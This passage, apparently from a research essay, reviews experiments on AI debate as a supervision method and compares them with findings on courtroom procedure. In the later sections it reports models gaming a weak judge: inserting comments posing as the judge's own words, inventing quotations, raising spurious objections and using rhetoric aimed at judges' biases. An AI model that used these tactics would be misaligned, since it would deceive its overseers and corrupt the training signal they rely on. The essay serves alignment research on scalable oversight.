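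In the experiment reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), 19 people, many of them competitive debaters at New York University, argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read, and could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after questioning a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer in half the sessions. When GPT-4 played the debaters and the adviser, the two methods did about equally well. A follow-up with AI debaters, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found that human judges did better than AI ones.

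Because the stories were fictional, the judges had almost no opinion beforehand. Michael and colleagues listed this as a limitation, and it matters here because much of the legal evidence concerns judges who start with an opinion.

### Judges who already believe something

In two later experiments, researchers chose judges for their beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of these judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In both experiments, some judges read a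 debate between two copies of a model and others questioned a single copy arguing for an assigned answer. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Mixed beliefs about science and technology | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

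Debate improved both groups of COVID-19 judges by about seven points. Its advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for the mainstream judges but only 5 for the sceptics, and the 5 points could be chance. Much of the 15-point advantage reflects the harm done by dishonest advisers. When the adviser argued for a falsehood, only about 40 per cent of the mainstream judges who had started out right kept the right answer.

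The improvement in the third row is larger, but those judges began below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that 58 per cent is better than chance. Debate seems to have corrected the judges' false beliefs more than it taught them the subject.

Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. When the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it, though it may just have been obeying the instruction. Rahman and colleagues also gave AI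 judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates, compared with 70 per cent for people.

### Debaters who use rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested debates written to exploit particular weaknesses in the judges, which the debaters in those experiments were not trying to do. The researchers generated 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to use early anchoring claims, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

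The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used it, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the estimate is for rhetoric already selected for swaying judges. This selection is arguably realistic, because training also favours arguments that win.

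Judges who correctly identified the side using the technique chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. This fits Diamond and Zeisel's suggestion that people discount a speaker they recognise as slanted. But only 30 per cent of judges correctly identified the side using the technique.

Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, 63 per cent of the time compared with 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, Liu and colleagues fixed the speaking order for each story, so the difference may come from the stories. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found an advantage for the second speaker instead. Experiments on trials have also had mixed results on speaking order, but AI debate can easily address the problem by having both debaters write at the same time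 and then showing the speeches in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

### Which legal findings carry over

In Lind and colleagues' study, partisans made lopsided cases look closer because the losing side searched harder than the leading one. This cause probably does not carry over to debate between two copies of a model with the same word limit, since they have no obvious reason to differ in effort. But equal space could have a similar effect, because a judge who reads 300 words for a strong answer and 300 for a hopeless one may think the question is closer than it is. Some of Carro and colleagues' AI judges became less accurate, which would fit this explanation, although the study did not test it. An experimenter could check for the effect by writing questions on which the full evidence splits 50–50, 25–75 or 10–90, and seeing whether the judge's stated probability after the debate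 drifts towards 50%.

In Levett and Kovera's study, an opposing expert made jurors distrust good and bad science alike. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75 per cent of the time. The half who first read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher, at 73 per cent against 69. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone.

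*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows that a judge can do better than this. In its experiments, one AI system proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second copy criticised it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic cut the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the share of correct ones it rejected. Debate did not help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked much less once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Scepticism therefore seems to carry over when the judge cannot or does not check what it hears. Future experiments should report errors on correct and incorrect solutions separately, since overall accuracy can hide the difference.

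Elasky and colleagues' critic was also free to agree with the solution, so it was more like a second investigator than an opposing advocate. Rounds of argument after its opening opinion gave no measurable benefit. The benefit may come from having an independent check, whether or not the two sides argue.

**Private and correlated information.** Block and colleagues found that adversarial procedure did better than inquisitorial procedure when the honest party had a clue to what the other was hiding, and worse when it had none. AI debate starts in the favourable case, because two copies of a model know nearly the same things. But a copy that has just spent hours on a task may know something about it that a fresh copy does not, and if both copies share a false belief, neither will expose it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with models by giving one debater a document that damages its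 case and the other either a hint of it or nothing.

Debate may also help less when the judge already has the information. Carro and colleagues suggest this as one reason their AI judges, which had probably learned many of the facts in training, gained so little from debate.

**The influence of counsel.** Murder defendants in Philadelphia did better with public defenders than with appointed lawyers. Michael and colleagues say that using the same model on both sides removes most of that kind of inequality. Some remains because models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, as the 2025 paper on debaters' beliefs found. This gives an advantage to the side the model believes, even when that side is wrong. Honest debaters can also argue badly. Michael and colleagues found that the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human debates.

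The Philadelphia method works better on machines than on people. If an AI judge hears 100 separate debates on one question and picks one answer 70 times and the other 30, at least 30 verdicts are wrong, whichever answer is right. Developers could run this test on the questions that matter most to them, but it would miss any error that the judge makes every time.

A lone investigator may be prone to confirmation bias. Schünemann's judges remembered less of the testimony if they had read the case file, and a person who has already seen a model's answer is in a similar position. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Debate seems to offer some protection. Mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' study abandoned a correct answer in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent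 of sessions with a single adviser.

None of this shows that debate beats a neutral investigator, because the single adviser in these experiments had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Diamond and Zeisel called some of the early inquisitorial conditions a parody, and the same objection applies here. A fairer test would give one model the same computing time as two debaters, tell it to report the best evidence for each answer, and compare the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues came closer by having their lone adviser defend its own solution, but it still argued for only one side.

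Panels of judges offer a partial remedy, as they do in court. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes after the debates, accuracy rose from 43 to 62.5 per cent, and to 65 per cent when confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Debate did not reliably help panels of AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Copies of a single model are not fully independent judges, and in panels made of them, judges with the right answer gave way to a wrong majority more readily than judges with the wrong answer gave way to a right one.

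**The threshold and the burden of proof.** A judge who picks the better answer applies a threshold of 0.5. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The judge should therefore set a higher threshold for accepting an answer.

This finding carries over directly, provided that the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent of the time when they reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence. Raising the requirement to 85 improved accuracy by only one more percentage point and left 28 per cent of the judgments. A developer would therefore have to set the threshold from measured accuracy on questions with known answers, rather than treat the judge's stated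 confidence as its probability of being right.

Debate also needs a rule for which side loses when the outcome is unclear. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, a judge could rule only for a side that has proved its point. The original proposal let the judge infer more, that a claim is probably true if a capable opponent failed to refute it. Shin's arbitrator draws this kind of conclusion from silence, but Block and Parker's referees failed to. Researchers could randomly assign the burden of proof across debates and count how often judges accept false claims and reject true ones under each rule.

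### When training looks for the judge's weaknesses

Courts seldom discover their mistakes, and Anderson and Heaton needed data from twelve years of murder cases to measure one difference between lawyers. AI developers, by contrast, can score thousands of verdicts against known answers, swap the debaters' sides, change one rule at a time and replace a judge that does badly.

But debaters can also learn from repetition. A trial lawyer argues before a new jury each time and rarely finds out which sentence persuaded it. A model in training may receive thousands of verdicts from the same judge, and training reinforces whatever won. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effects of this repetition by training a Google model on mathematics problems, with the verdicts of a weaker, unchanging AI judge as the reward. They kept the correct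 answers out of training and used them to measure what the model was learning.

When the model was trained with the judge but no critic, its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, which appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers less than a third of the way through training. When a copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so training on them works better where they exist.

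This is the best evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge from a persuasive model, but the protection depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Two copies of the same model can therefore be badly matched if one role is easier to win. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

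Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction. Similarly, Simon's partisan investigators remained biased after being told to be fair. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first copy reply made the verdicts more reliable, as redirect examination does in Fluet and Lanzi's model. Software that verifies quotations, like the one Michael and colleagues used, should easily stop the critic from inventing them, but it would not prevent misleading interpretations of real quotations.

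Boudreau and McCubbins could fine every lie only because they knew the answers. AI developers have the same advantage in mathematics, but not on the questions for which they most need debate, such as whether a research plan is sound or a system is safe to use. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive falsehoods harder to recognise on such questions. Experimenters could study this risk by training debaters against a judge with a known bias, using questions whose answers the experimenters know but withhold, and checking whether wrong answers win more often as training continues. Liu and colleagues' 8.6 points came from rhetoric that had not been trained against the human judges, so training might well produce stronger rhetoric.
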